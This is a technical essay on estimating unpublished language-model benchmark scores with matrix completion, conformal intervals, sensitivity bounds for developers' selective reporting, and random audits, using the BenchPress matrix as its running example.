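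Ma and Chen (2019), in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*, estimate the probability that each score is observed from the pattern of gaps alone. They write a 1 in every observed cell and a 0 in every empty one, which gives a table with nothing missing. They assume the log-odds of observation have a small nuclear norm, as they would if a few hidden factors determined who reports what. Their method finds the log-odds that make the observed pattern most likely, with limits on the nuclear norm and the size of each entry, and converts them into probabilities. In their experiments, weighting by these estimates typically gave predictions at least as accurate as weighting by the two kinds of estimate that need extra data.

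Their theorem limits the average squared error in the estimated probabilities to

4eτ (1/√m + 1/√n)

for a table with m rows and n columns. Here e is about 2.718, and τ is the limit on the nuclear norm of the log-odds, divided by √(mn). For an 84-by-133 table, the bound is 2.1τ. Even if every cell had the same 23.3% chance of being observed, τ would have to be at least 1.19, which makes the bound 2.5. A squared error in a probability can never exceed 1, so the theorem is uninformative for a table this small. The estimates might still be useful in practice.

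Weighting can correct for selection on residuals only if the publication probabilities are right. In the case where developers publish 75% of positive residuals and 25% of negative ones, counting each published negative residual three times as heavily as a positive one would bring the average back to zero. A small set of randomly chosen tests could help to estimate these probabilities by showing how common each level of score is before developers choose which scores to report.

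The pattern of missing scores alone can't reveal the reporting probabilities, and Ma and Chen assume that, given those probabilities, chance alone decides which scores are reported. Two scores with the same estimated probability get the same weight, even if one was reported because of a lucky result. The method also fails when some kinds of scores have no chance of being reported, because no weight can make up for their absence. Very small probabilities cause nearly as much trouble because they give a few noisy scores enormous weights.

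### Modelling scores and gaps together

A developer's choice of benchmarks can be evidence about a model. If two models have similar general scores, but one developer publishes six coding results and the other publishes none, the first model may well be better at coding. *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses this information by fitting the scores and the pattern of missing scores together.

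Their model has two parts. One predicts a score as a sum of trait-times-weight products, plus a row offset and a residual. The other uses a similar sum to predict the log-odds that the cell is observed. Each row has a single, longer list of hidden traits, and each column has a corresponding list. Both parts take combinations from these lists, and those combinations can overlap fully, partly or not at all. This flexibility suits benchmark scores because a factor such as a regional reporting convention may affect which results appear without affecting the scores.

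The program first fits the two parts separately. It then improves them together by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all their parameters to reduce a weighted sum of their errors.

In simulations with 300 to 1,500 rows, joint fitting was more accurate than separate fitting whenever the scores and the pattern of missing scores shared hidden traits, and the benefit grew with the amount they shared. When they shared none, the two methods gave nearly identical results. Both methods became less accurate when the table was small and only 15% of its cells were observed, though sharing reduced the loss of accuracy.

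Chen, Niu and colleagues also tested the method on 97,953 MovieLens ratings, which fill about 9% of a table of 943 users and 1,152 films. The joint model's typical error was more than 0.02 stars lower than each competitor's on a five-star scale. Weighting by estimated probabilities did worse than uncorrected Soft-Impute. With so few cells observed, the estimated probabilities are small and their inverses unstable. Users had chosen to give all the test ratings, so this experiment does not show whether the joint model predicts better for films that people avoided.

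The guarantee requires every cell to have some chance of being observed, and the possible error grows quickly as the smallest chance falls. Leaving out a constant, the average squared error is of the order of

(π₊ / π₋²) × K / (the shorter side of the table)

where π₊ and π₋ are the highest and lowest chances of observation, and K is the larger of the two parts' numbers of factors. If all chances were 23.3%, two factors and 84 rows would give 0.10. If they ranged from 5% to 90%, the result would be 8.6, or 84 times as large.

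The guarantee also assumes that the residuals are independent of which cells are observed. The joint model can learn that companies with strong coding models report coding tests, but the theory doesn't cover a company that leaves out a coding result because it was unexpectedly low. Chen, Niu and colleagues suggest extending the model so that a cell's chance of being observed can depend directly on its value, but have not yet done so.

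A table of 84 models is much smaller than the simulated tables. But we know whether a score is reported for each of its 11,172 cells, which is over four times the number of scores. That may be enough data to fit a simple model of which scores are missing, though nobody has shown that this would improve predictions of benchmark scores.

### Predicting from a complete block

Synthetic nearest neighbours, the method that Agarwal and colleagues propose, doesn't require estimating any probabilities. To predict a model's score on a benchmark, it uses other models that have a score on that benchmark, called anchor rows, and other benchmarks on which the target model has a score, called anchor columns. Every model in the anchor rows must also have a score on every benchmark in the anchor columns.

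In the table below, the target model is T and the target benchmark is S.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Model T | 50 | 60 | 40 | ? |

On P, Q and R, Model T's scores are half of A's plus half of B's. Applying the same weights to their scores on S gives 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 50. For larger blocks, the method first reduces noise by keeping only the leading layers of the block's singular value decomposition, then predicts the score in the same way. No single model has to resemble T, as long as some weighted combination of models does.

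Some models' developers may have been unable to publish a score on S. We can still estimate T's score on S if the anchor models' traits can be combined to give T's traits, and the anchor benchmarks' weights can be combined to give S's weights. For instance, OpenAI's models could serve as anchors for estimating how a rival's model would do on Expert-SWE, OpenAI's private test. The estimate would be unreliable if the rival's model had strengths that none of OpenAI's models shared.

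Agarwal and colleagues also give a formula for the main part of the error. With β for the weights on the anchor models, α for the weights on the anchor benchmarks and the same residual variance σ² everywhere, the variance is

σ² (Σβ² + Σα² + Σβ² × Σα²)

With one anchor model and one anchor benchmark, each with a weight of 1, the variance is 3σ², the same as for a single three-cell route. In the example, the benchmark weights are 0.39, −0.03 and 0.81, so the variance is 1.7σ². With residuals of 5 points, the typical error in the low-rank part of the prediction is 6.5 points.

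In simulations without noise, Agarwal and colleagues compared their method, synthetic nearest neighbours, with two others that they had corrected for unequal chances of observation. When an entry's value affected its chance of appearing, the corrected methods had considerably larger errors. When some entries had no chance of appearing, synthetic nearest neighbours again had the lowest average error, but its results varied more between trials. In a separate test with noise, its 90% confidence intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, even in 25-by-25 tables. That test was unusually favourable because only one cell was missing and the researchers supplied the correct rank.

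The BenchPress matrix is far too small for the guarantee to apply. Guaranteeing an error within 5 points on a 100-point scale at rank 2 requires a block with on the order of 400 anchor rows and 40,000 anchor columns, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method can still run on much smaller blocks. For example, the 42 models with scores on the same four benchmarks could help predict the fourth score of a model that has only three.

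None of this protects against selection on residuals, which Agarwal and colleagues assume does not occur. The anchor scores are themselves published scores, and if they are all 4 points too high, a prediction made from their weighted combination will be too high by some or all of that amount. The confidence intervals do not account for this bias.

### When only high scores are visible

If we know the rule for hiding scores, we can infer something about a score from the fact that it is missing. In *Symmetric Matrix Completion with ReLU Sampling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) study tables in which every non-negative entry is visible and every negative entry is missing, so a missing entry must be negative. ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a function in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero.

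Liu and colleagues study symmetric tables, with the same items as rows and columns. Each item has r traits, and an entry is the sum of the products of two items' traits. If two items' traits have matching signs, every product is positive, so the entry is positive and therefore visible. Grouping the items by the signs of their traits produces 2ʳ complete blocks along the diagonal, or four when each item has two traits. Liu and colleagues prove that, without noise, the visible entries determine the whole table if the traits within each group are varied enough and at least r² suitable entries link each block to the next.

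Finding the solution depends on using the rule that determines which entries are missing. Gradient descent from random starting points usually settled on a wrong table, with an error about half the size of the true table. Liu and colleagues knew that every missing entry was negative. When they started with random negative numbers in the gaps, the error fell below one part in ten billion.

When entries are noisy, the noisy value determines whether each one is visible, as it would for a developer who sees a test result before deciding whether to report it. Liu and colleagues' error bound for this case is proportional to the total size of the noise. The bound holds even if the errors in the visible entries don't average zero, but the estimates may then still be biased.

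An evaluation matrix lacks the structure this method needs. Its rows and columns represent different things, models and benchmarks, so it isn't symmetric and has no complete blocks along a diagonal. More importantly, developers do not follow a known cut-off, and many scores are missing because nobody ran the tests, so filling every gap with a low score would be a serious mistake. But if a developer committed to publishing every result above 50 on a fixed list of benchmarks, each gap on that list would mean that the score was 50 or lower.

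Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, tested a similar kind of selection on individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a discrimination a (how sharply it separates strong from weak models) and an easiness b. With their default settings, the log-odds of a correct answer are aθ + b.

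One study simulated 1,000 models answering 1,000 questions and removed answers in three ways. In the missing-completely-at-random case, it hid up to 80% of the table by chance. In the missing-at-random case, the chance that an answer was hidden increased with its row and column numbers, regardless of what the answer was. In the missing-not-at-random case, it picked some questions by chance and hid every wrong answer to them.

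Qu and colleagues report that their method continued to rank the models and questions accurately in the not-at-random case, while an established program, mirt, failed to produce estimates. Their method could still rank the models because the unaffected questions kept both their right and wrong answers. But if only correct answers to an affected question are visible, raising its easiness always improves the fit, so its difficulty can't be estimated from those answers. The simulation is therefore encouraging evidence about estimating models' general ability, but weaker evidence about the hidden answers.

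### Which methods suit 84 models

| Method | What may affect publication | Cells with no chance of publication | Use on an 84-by-133 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by estimated probability | Model and benchmark traits; also the score itself if random tests are available | Fails | Possible, but unstable for rarely reported cells |
| Joint model of scores and gaps | Model and benchmark traits | No guarantee | Possible, but smaller than any table in its simulations |
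| Synthetic nearest neighbours | Model and benchmark traits, in any way | Works if there is a suitable complete block | The best fit, for cells that have such a block |
| ReLU sampling | The score itself, including noise | Works under its known cut-off | Does not apply |

Synthetic nearest neighbours is the most suitable of the four because it allows for private tests and can leave a cell blank when the data around it are too sparse. An analyst can also easily inspect the basis of each prediction by listing the models and benchmarks in the block. For selection on residuals, however, the only usable correction in the table is weighting with the help of randomly chosen tests. Without such tests, the analyst has to assume how strong the selection is.

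### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst can't determine the strength of selection from published scores alone. Suppose a model's published scores average 64. The factors might imply an average of 60, with the developer hiding the negative residuals, or an average of 64, with the developer hiding nothing. If the residuals in the second case had the same lopsided shape as the selected residuals in the first, the published data would be identical. An analyst who assumes that residuals are normally distributed could try to use the shape to tell the cases apart, but the result would depend entirely on that assumption.

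The safest approach is to calculate the lowest and highest possible values, often called worst-case or Manski bounds. Suppose a benchmark has scores for 42 of 84 models, with an average of 60. If the missing scores were all 0, the average for all 84 models would be 30, and if they were all 100, it would be 80. The true average must lie between 30 and 80, whatever the developers' reasons for leaving scores out. For a single missing score, the bounds are just 0 and 100.

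If we assume the missing scores are no higher on average than the published ones, the range for the average of all 84 models narrows to between 30 and 60. That assumption is plausible when developers hide their own poor results, but less so when they choose which of their rivals' scores to publish, since they may prefer to show low ones.

An analyst can narrow the range much more by combining a low-rank prediction with a limit on the strength of selection. Let G be the largest ratio between the chances of publishing any two results that differ only in their residuals. With G at 3, the result most likely to appear is at most three times as likely to be published as the one least likely to appear. For normal residuals with a standard deviation of σ, the average published residual is at most

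σ × (G − 1)φ(t) / (1 + (G − 1)Q(t))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve, Q(t) is the share of the curve above t, and t is the cut-off that makes the expression largest. The most harmful rule within the limit is therefore a sharp one, in which every residual above tσ has the highest chance of publication and every other residual has the lowest.

The table assumes that σ is 5 points and that 23.3% of cells are filled, as in the BenchPress matrix. The last column shows the largest average overstatement across all empty cells if the same limit applies throughout the matrix.

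| Highest ratio of publication chances | Published scores too high by at most | Predictions for empty cells too high by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection on residuals) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 5.9 |

For the benchmark with 42 scores, suppose the low-rank prediction for the 42 missing models averages 50. Half of the column is filled, so a ratio of 3 allows an overstatement of up to 4.4 points. If selection favours high residuals, the missing scores average between 45.6 and 50, which puts the average for all 84 models between 52.8 and 55, compared with a worst-case range of 30 to 80. Nearly all of this narrowing comes from assuming that the low-rank model is right and that selection is limited, so the true average could fall outside the narrower range if either assumption is wrong.

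The same calculation can show how much selection is needed to overturn a conclusion. If a model's predicted score is 4 points above a rival's measured score, the lead disappears on average when developers are just under 5 times as likely to publish a good surprise as a bad one. A reader who thinks this ratio is at most 2 can treat selection as too weak to explain the lead, although ordinary prediction error still could. Someone who suspects that a particular company ran the test and withheld the result would need to allow for a larger overstatement, because the table averages over many cells that nobody tested.

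Targeted training needs a separate allowance. If an analyst thinks it raises scores by as much as 3 points on the benchmarks a developer plans to publish, without improving scores on others, the prediction for a benchmark the developer didn't plan to publish could be another 3 points too high. With a publication ratio of 3, the prediction could then be up to 5.8 points too high in total, so a prediction of 70 would become a range of 64.2 to 70 before allowing for ordinary error.

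## Testing predictions and choosing further evaluations

Published scores can't show how strongly developers select which results to report. The usual test of a predictor hides some of those scores and predicts them from the others, so it can't show this either. Predicting scores for newly released models is a harder test. The most direct evidence would come from running models on benchmarks for which they have no published scores.

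### What a held-out test measures

The main BenchPress test hides a random sample of the 2,604 published scores. Its median error of 4.6 points therefore applies only to published scores, which fill 23.3% of the table. The typical error on the other 76.7% could be 8 points, or 20, without changing that result. Repeating the test with ten random splits makes the figure more stable, but every split still uses only published scores.

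Many missing scores belong to models with few reported results. Testers can imitate this by hiding more of each model's known scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid three quarters of each model's scores instead of half, the prediction error increased. But testers can't imitate the results that developers held back, because somebody chose to publish every score that is available to hide.

The hidden scores also come from many sources that ran their tests in different ways. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore describe BenchPress as predicting the scores that would appear in the public record, which may differ from those a controlled rerun would produce.

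### Trust scores and 90% intervals

BenchPress gives each prediction a risk score. A small neural network estimates the likely size of the error from two kinds of information. The first is disagreement among predictors, measured by how much the prediction changes with the penalty λ and how far it is from the predictions of twelve other strong methods. The second is how much support the matrix provides for the prediction, such as the number of known scores for the model and the benchmark and how closely other models and benchmarks track them.

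The risk score separates accurate predictions from inaccurate ones fairly well on published cells. The median error is 1.83 points for the 20% of predictions with the lowest risk, 2.51 for the lowest 40% and 3.10 for the lowest 60%. BenchPress also converts risk into a trust probability, which is the share of past predictions with similar risk that came within a chosen number of points of the true score.

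These results may be slightly too optimistic. The main test makes about 20,000 predictions of only 2,604 scores, so the same score appears in several test folds. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe training the network for each fold on all the other folds, which can include prediction errors for the same score from a different random split.

BenchPress sets the width of its intervals using conformal prediction, a method based on past errors. It divides each past error by the risk score of the cell where it occurred and finds the value that 90% of these ratios don't exceed. It then multiplies this value by a new cell's risk score to get the distance from the prediction to each end of the interval. If the value is 2.5 and the new cell's risk score is 4, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 10 points.

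The 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 70 has a range of roughly 56 to 84. The 80% intervals are about 20 points wide and the 95% intervals about 35. If errors followed a normal distribution, a median error of 4.6 points would imply a 90% interval about 23 points wide. The actual interval is wider because of occasional large misses, which barely affect the median.

Prediction intervals are narrower when more scores on a benchmark are known. In the experiment on 23 popular benchmarks, the median width of an 80% interval fell from 32.3 points with five known scores on a benchmark to 23.0 points with twenty. In each case, the intervals contained almost exactly 80% of the hidden scores.

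That coverage holds for published scores hidden for testing. Conformal prediction assumes that a new error is equally likely to fall at any rank among the past errors, and selective reporting breaks this assumption. Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points, so a 90% interval extends about 13 points each way. If predictions for unpublished scores are 4 points too high on average and the spread stays the same, the interval contains the true score 86% of the time, or 74% if they are 8 points too high.

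### Intervals that allow for unequal reporting

*Conformalized matrix completion* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2023) adapts conformal prediction to cells with different chances of being observed. It weights the prediction error on each observed cell by (1 − p)/p, where p is that cell's chance of being observed. An observed cell with a 10% chance gets a weight of 9, because about nine similar cells are missing for each one observed. A cell with a 50% chance gets a weight of 1.

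The method works with any predictor and doesn't require the table to have low rank. However, every cell must have some chance of being published, and cells must be published independently of one another. A launch announcement that fills a group of cells at once violates the second requirement. The guarantee holds on average over all missing cells, so the intervals can be too narrow for one model and too wide for another.

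A missing cell can make every interval infinitely wide even if its chance of publication is above zero. Suppose an analyst sets aside a quarter of the BenchPress scores to calibrate the intervals. If the publication probabilities are correct, the weights of those scores add up to about a quarter of the number of empty cells, or 2,142. The method then adds an imaginary, infinitely large error and gives it the largest weight of any missing cell. If that weight exceeds 238, it makes up more than 10% of the new total, and every 90% interval becomes infinitely wide. This happens if even one missing cell has a chance of publication below about 0.4%.

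An analyst has to estimate the probability that each benchmark score is published, and errors in the resulting weights reduce the guaranteed coverage. Gui and colleagues show that this loss of coverage is at most of the order of √(log(longer side)/shorter side) if a cell's log-odds of publication are the sum of a model term and a benchmark term. Ignoring the unspecified constant, the bound is 0.24 for an 84-by-133 table, which would lower a 90% guarantee to 66%.

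If the true probabilities were known, the method would work even when developers hide disappointing results, because p can depend on the score itself. For example, if developers publish 75% of positive residuals and 25% of negative ones, the negative ones need nine times the weight. Probabilities estimated only from the model and the benchmark would not give them that extra weight.

In simulations with 500-by-500 tables, the method's coverage was close to 90% in most cases. It was slightly below 90% when the hardest entries to predict were also the least likely to be observed and the method used estimates of the observation probabilities. On a table of daily sales at 1,115 shops, the method's coverage stayed around 90%, while the coverage of intervals that assumed the low-rank model was correct fell to 75% at some ranks. Gui and colleagues created the gaps in that table themselves, so the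 experiment doesn't test gaps that come from people's choices.

Lunde, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* that when the reason for the gaps is unknown, one cannot expect intervals for missing entries to be valid at a fixed sample size. Their alternative is valid only in the limit of ever larger tables. It allows hidden traits to affect both an entry's value and its chance of being observed, but assumes that the residual does not affect that chance. It also applies to networks, where the rows and columns are the same items.

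BenchPress users also tend to look up cells with striking predictions, such as the highest ones, which are more likely than others to be overestimates. Lunde and colleagues do address this problem by proving that, under further conditions, their intervals keep their coverage in the limit for missing entries whose predictions exceed a chosen threshold.

### Predicting new releases

Predicting scores for a newly released model is harder than predicting randomly hidden scores, because the predictor has less information. To test this harder case, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 published scores. For each model, they trained BenchPress only on models released earlier, revealed one, five or ten of the model's scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and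 2.57 with ten.

The improvement is partly an artefact, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. The typical model in the test has 34 scores, so when ten are known, 29% of the "predictions" are automatically perfect.

| Model | Published scores | Error with 1 known | With 5 known | With 10 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
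| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

BenchPress seems to predict Grok 3 Beta's scores almost perfectly from ten known scores, but those ten are nearly half of the model's scores. For the three models with the most scores, going from five known scores to ten improves the predictions much less.

For a model with 34 scores and normally distributed errors, removing the zeros would raise the published medians to about 9.5, 6.0 and 4.6 points on the scores that BenchPress had to predict. With five known scores, the standard deviation of the errors would be about 8.9 points, compared with the 7.2 implied by the published median.

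The test can also give BenchPress results that were published after the target model came out, because the older models' rows come from the May 2026 matrix. The test still covers only published scores.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, using a table of scores that one organisation had filled in. They took 38 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard, computed a general capability factor from five of its six benchmarks, and predicted later models' scores on the sixth. The root-mean-square error was 6.8 points, compared with 14.6 for predictions from release date alone.

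### When new models beat all earlier ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies the related problem of estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to at most 50 of the questions. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with question-by-question results for at least 84 models on each. One method treats the task as low-rank matrix completion.

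When the models to be predicted were chosen at random, most of the methods beat the obvious estimate, the model's average on a random sample of questions. One of the best methods was very simple: it draws questions at random and uses regression on other models' results to convert the answers into an overall score. This method reduced the average error by 37%.

The researchers then tried to predict the best models' scores from weaker models' results, as evaluators must do when a new model outperforms all its predecessors. Most methods were no longer more accurate than the plain average of the sampled questions. The regression was fitted to the relationship between weaker models' answers to a few questions and their overall scores, and that relationship didn't hold for the best models. One method based on augmented inverse propensity weighting, which uses predictions only to adjust the sample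 average, was still more accurate, but the improvement was modest and shrank as the gap between the new models and the weaker ones grew.

This result is about questions within a benchmark, so the size of the decline may not carry over to BenchPress. But BenchPress is at a disadvantage in one respect, because it has no sample average to fall back on when a model has not been tested on a benchmark at all.

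The finding also suggests that BenchPress's good results for high-scoring models may not extend to a model clearly stronger than every other model in the matrix. In the random held-out test, BenchPress can compare a strong model with others of similar strength, but here it would have none to use.

### A random audit of unpublished cells

Measuring the error in predictions of missing scores requires running the tests for a random sample of them. An auditor would first list the missing scores that can be measured, leaving out private benchmarks, withdrawn models and tests that need input a model can't accept. The auditor would then choose scores from the list at random, record the predictions, have an independent organisation run the tests, and publish every result. The average difference between predictions and results estimates the bias for the whole list. Developers' motives for leaving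 out scores don't affect this estimate, because the sample is random.

If an audit covers 30 cells and the errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average bias has a standard error of 8/√30, or about 1.5 points, and a 95% range of about 3 points in each direction. When developers publish only positive residuals, predictions for withheld results are 8 points too high, and the audit would clearly detect this. But it could easily miss a bias of 2.8 points, the most that a publication ratio of 3 allows. An audit would need about 64 cells to have an 80% chance of detecting that bias.

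The same 30 cells would test the 90% intervals. If the intervals were well calibrated, about 27 of the 30 results would fall inside them, and the chance of 22 or fewer falling inside would be less than 1%.

A sample from the whole table could still miss withholding that is serious but rare. Suppose predictions are 8 points too high in a tenth of the empty cells and unbiased in the others. The average bias is then 0.8 points, so an audit would need nearly 800 cells to have the same chance of detecting it. It would take fewer evaluations to draw a separate sample from cells where withholding is most plausible, such as popular benchmarks that a developer left out of its own announcement.

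The auditor's testing software and settings could also shift the scores. Rerunning some published cells with the same setup would reveal such a shift. If predictions were 5 points too high for the unpublished cells and 2 points too high for published cells whose scores the predictor hadn't seen, the 3-point difference would be the extra bias for unpublished cells. With 30 cells in each group, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.1 points.

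Marlin and colleagues asked listeners to rate songs drawn at random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not do the equivalent for benchmarks. All their accuracy tests, including those on HELM, Every Eval Ever and new releases, compare predictions with scores that were already in a table.

### Choosing benchmarks that predict the rest

Someone testing a new model may prefer to spend the budget on improving predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose benchmarks for this purpose with a greedy search. It starts with no benchmarks, tries adding each one, keeps the one that reduces the median error most, and repeats. At every step, BenchPress predicts a model's other published scores using only its scores on the chosen benchmarks.

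The first five choices were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning puzzles. Together they gave a median error of 3.93 points. A search limited to cheap benchmarks chose GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the code-editing test Aider Polyglot, and two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2026. This set gave a median error of 4.55 points. The best of all 53,130 possible sets of five from the 25 cheap benchmarks was only slightly better, with an error of 4.47 points.

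But both figures are too optimistic for a new model. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the benchmarks and measured prediction accuracy on the same matrix. Both figures also include scores on the chosen benchmarks, which count as zero error because BenchPress is given them. With five benchmarks, these could make up as many as 420 of the 2,604 scores. In that case, if errors are normally distributed, the 3.93 would correspond to about 5.0 points on the scores BenchPress had to predict.

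Counting known scores as having zero prediction error also favours popular benchmarks, because they have more known scores. The comparison with randomly chosen benchmarks has a similar problem. With 23.3% of the cells filled, the average model has scores on only 1.2 of five random benchmarks, but on more of the popular ones. The greedy sets clearly beat random sets in this test, but partly because they provide more scores to predict from.

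Smola measures a selection's accuracy on models that played no part in choosing it. The main comparison is between two kinds of objective. Information objectives, which engineers use to place sensors, look for scores that are hard to predict from one another (entropy) or that reveal the most about the unselected scores (mutual information). Coverage objectives reward a selection for predicting every benchmark well. The simplest of these, facility location, maximises

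Σⱼ max(rᵢⱼ, 0)

where the sum runs over all benchmarks j, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between j and the selected benchmark i that tracks it best.

A suite might contain three nearly identical chemistry tests, two tests weakly related to them, a noisy average of those two, and one test unrelated to everything else. If only two can be chosen, facility location picks a chemistry test and the average, which together represent every test except the unrelated one. Entropy also starts with a chemistry test, but then picks the unrelated test because chemistry predicts it worst, even though its score doesn't help predict any other.

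The table gives the share of variance (R²) that five selected benchmarks explained for models held out of the selection.

| Selection rule | MMLU subjects | Text embedding | Nine leaderboards | Early BenchPress matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 0.919 | 0.767 | 0.614 | 0.053 |
| Explained variance (also coverage) | 0.920 | 0.790 | 0.593 | −0.085 |
| Mutual information | 0.906 | 0.767 | 0.465 | −0.059 |
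| Entropy | 0.913 | 0.746 | 0.503 | −0.300 |
| Random | 0.890 | 0.744 | 0.563 | 0.120 |

Across 11 tables, facility location was never significantly worse than either information objective and was significantly better in about half of the comparisons. Smola recommended mutual information in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew the advice because the evidence depended on how rounding errors broke a tie.

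No selection rule was significantly better than choosing at random on the early BenchPress matrix, where the estimated correlations are too poor to show which benchmarks are good predictors. Selection may work better on the newer, larger matrix, but only a test on held-out models would show that.

Careful selection of benchmarks helps most when only a few can be run. On the text-embedding table, facility location's R² exceeded that of random choice by 0.157 with one benchmark and by 0.023 with five. Accounting for each subject's length also helped when selection was limited to 1% of MMLU's questions, raising R² from 0.373 to 0.836.

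Facility location also worked reasonably well on later models. With five benchmarks, it had the highest R² on new models from two leaderboards and came close to the highest on a third.

### Spreading runs across the table

An institute that can test any model on any benchmark can choose which individual cells to fill, and graph theory suggests spreading them evenly. In an additive table, where effective resistance determines the error, a new run helps most where scores are scarce. The accompanying table gives an example with a model that has 15 scores and a benchmark that has 8, assuming that all other scores are well measured. It shows how much one run reduces the total variance of the predicted offsets over the other missing cells in that row and column, in units of σ².

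| Run | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|
| The sparse model on the sparse benchmark | 1.4 |
| A well-tested model on the sparse benchmark | 1.0 |
| The sparse model on a well-tested benchmark | 0.5 |

The first run is the most useful because it improves both the row and the column. Repeatedly choosing such cells evens out the number of observed scores across rows and across columns, which brings the table closer to meeting the conditions of the fixed-pattern theorems.

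Spreading runs evenly does not account for what the benchmarks measure. The coverage rules do, but they need enough shared scores to estimate correlations. For a table as sparse as BenchPress's, it seems sensible to spread runs across subjects first, then favour rows and columns with few scores within each subject.

### The best predictor may be a poor check

A benchmark that predicts many others is often one that nearly every developer publishes. GPQA Diamond comes first in every BenchPress selection, whether the aim is accurate scores or correct rankings. But if developers publish it whatever the result, running it on more models reveals almost nothing about withheld results. Evaluators could learn much more about those by running a less predictive benchmark that one company conspicuously left out of its announcement.

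Suppose an evaluator can run only one more benchmark on a new model. Running benchmark A would reduce the error on ten other predictions by a point each, and every developer reports A. Benchmark B is unrelated to those ten, but the developer reported it for its previous three models and not for this one. The evaluator should run A if the goal is to fill in the table of scores, and B if the goal is to investigate selective reporting. A single low score on B would not prove that the developer withheld a result, because the developer may never have run B and ordinary prediction errors are large.

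Cells chosen for their predictive value are also a poor sample for an audit, because they may differ systematically from the other empty cells. Evaluators can divide the budget, choosing some runs for prediction and others at random. Or they can choose every run at random but give cells that are more useful for prediction a higher chance of being drawn. A cell that is three times as likely to be drawn as another then counts a third as much in the estimate of average bias. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased as long as every cell on the list has some chance of being drawn.

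### Correcting predictions with random measurements

Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, use matrix completion without having to trust it. Their table has a row for each model and a column for each prompt in a test. Earlier models have scores on many prompts, while a new model answers only a small random sample. The program completes the table and estimates the new model's average as

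average measured score − (average prediction for the sampled prompts − average prediction for all prompts)

Suppose a model answers 100 of 1,000 prompts and its average score is 62. The predictions in the completed table average 66 for those 100 prompts and 65 for all 1,000, which suggests that the sampled prompts were one point easier than the full set. The corrected estimate for the full set is 62 − (66 − 65) = 61. If an error raised every prediction by 10 points, both averages in the brackets would rise by 10 and the estimate would still be 61.

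The prediction for a sampled prompt must not depend on the new model's score on that prompt. CollabEval therefore divides the prompts into groups, hides the new models' scores on one group at a time, and fills in the table from the remaining scores.

Better predictions make the estimate more precise, and poor ones don't bias it. Across five text-generation benchmarks, Fisch and colleagues found confidence intervals up to 30% narrower than those from the measured scores alone. Achieving that 30% reduction without predictions would require measuring about twice as many prompts. The method requires the choice of prompts to be independent of the prompts themselves, so it would fail if someone selected them after seeing which ones the model answered well.

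The same arithmetic would work for an audit of an evaluation matrix. Suppose BenchPress's predictions for all the cells on the auditor's list average 55, and the results for 30 cells chosen at random from the list average 3 points below their predictions. The estimated average for the whole list is then 52. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The average of the 30 results alone would have a standard error of about 3.7 points if the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

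This estimate stays unbiased even if developers withheld every bad result. But it is an average, so individual predictions could still be far off, and subtracting 3 points from all of them would make some worse.

### A proposed certificate for unseen tasks

In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues claim a stronger guarantee, with intervals for a model's scores on tasks it has not taken. They assume that the table of scores is low-rank, plus noise that is rarely large. Under that assumption, they prove that if the table has rank r, fewer than r tasks can't give a useful guarantee, because two models could have the same scores on all of those tasks and differ on the next one.

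The interval widens with noise and narrows as the smallest singular value of the selected tasks' weights increases. Five tasks with weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 on a single factor would give an interval one fifth as wide as five tasks with weights of −0.2 to 0.2. The result is for an "oracle", which in statistics usually means a method that knows quantities an analyst would have to estimate, here presumably the true task weights. Estimating them from a sparse table would add error.

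The tests covered 157 public models and 86 tasks from six suites. The effective rank was eight. Coverage of the 95% prediction intervals was within 0.8 percentage points of the target, and choosing the tasks carefully instead of at random halved the width of the intervals. At that rank, five benchmarks would be too few for a useful certificate, although predictions from five can still be accurate on average.

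Their selection rule maximises a determinant, which is called D-optimality. Smola notes that entropy is also a D-optimality criterion, and found that selecting benchmarks by entropy gave worse predictions than the coverage objectives. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because entropy, as Smola uses it, includes everything unusual about a benchmark, while the certificate's rule covers only the factors that tasks share under the model's assumptions.

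The certificate can't show whether predictions for unpublished cells are biased. If developers drop disappointing results, intervals built on published scores will be centred too high. Coverage on 86 tasks from six suites is evidence about similar tasks, but the scores missing from a company's announcement may be for tasks of a different kind.
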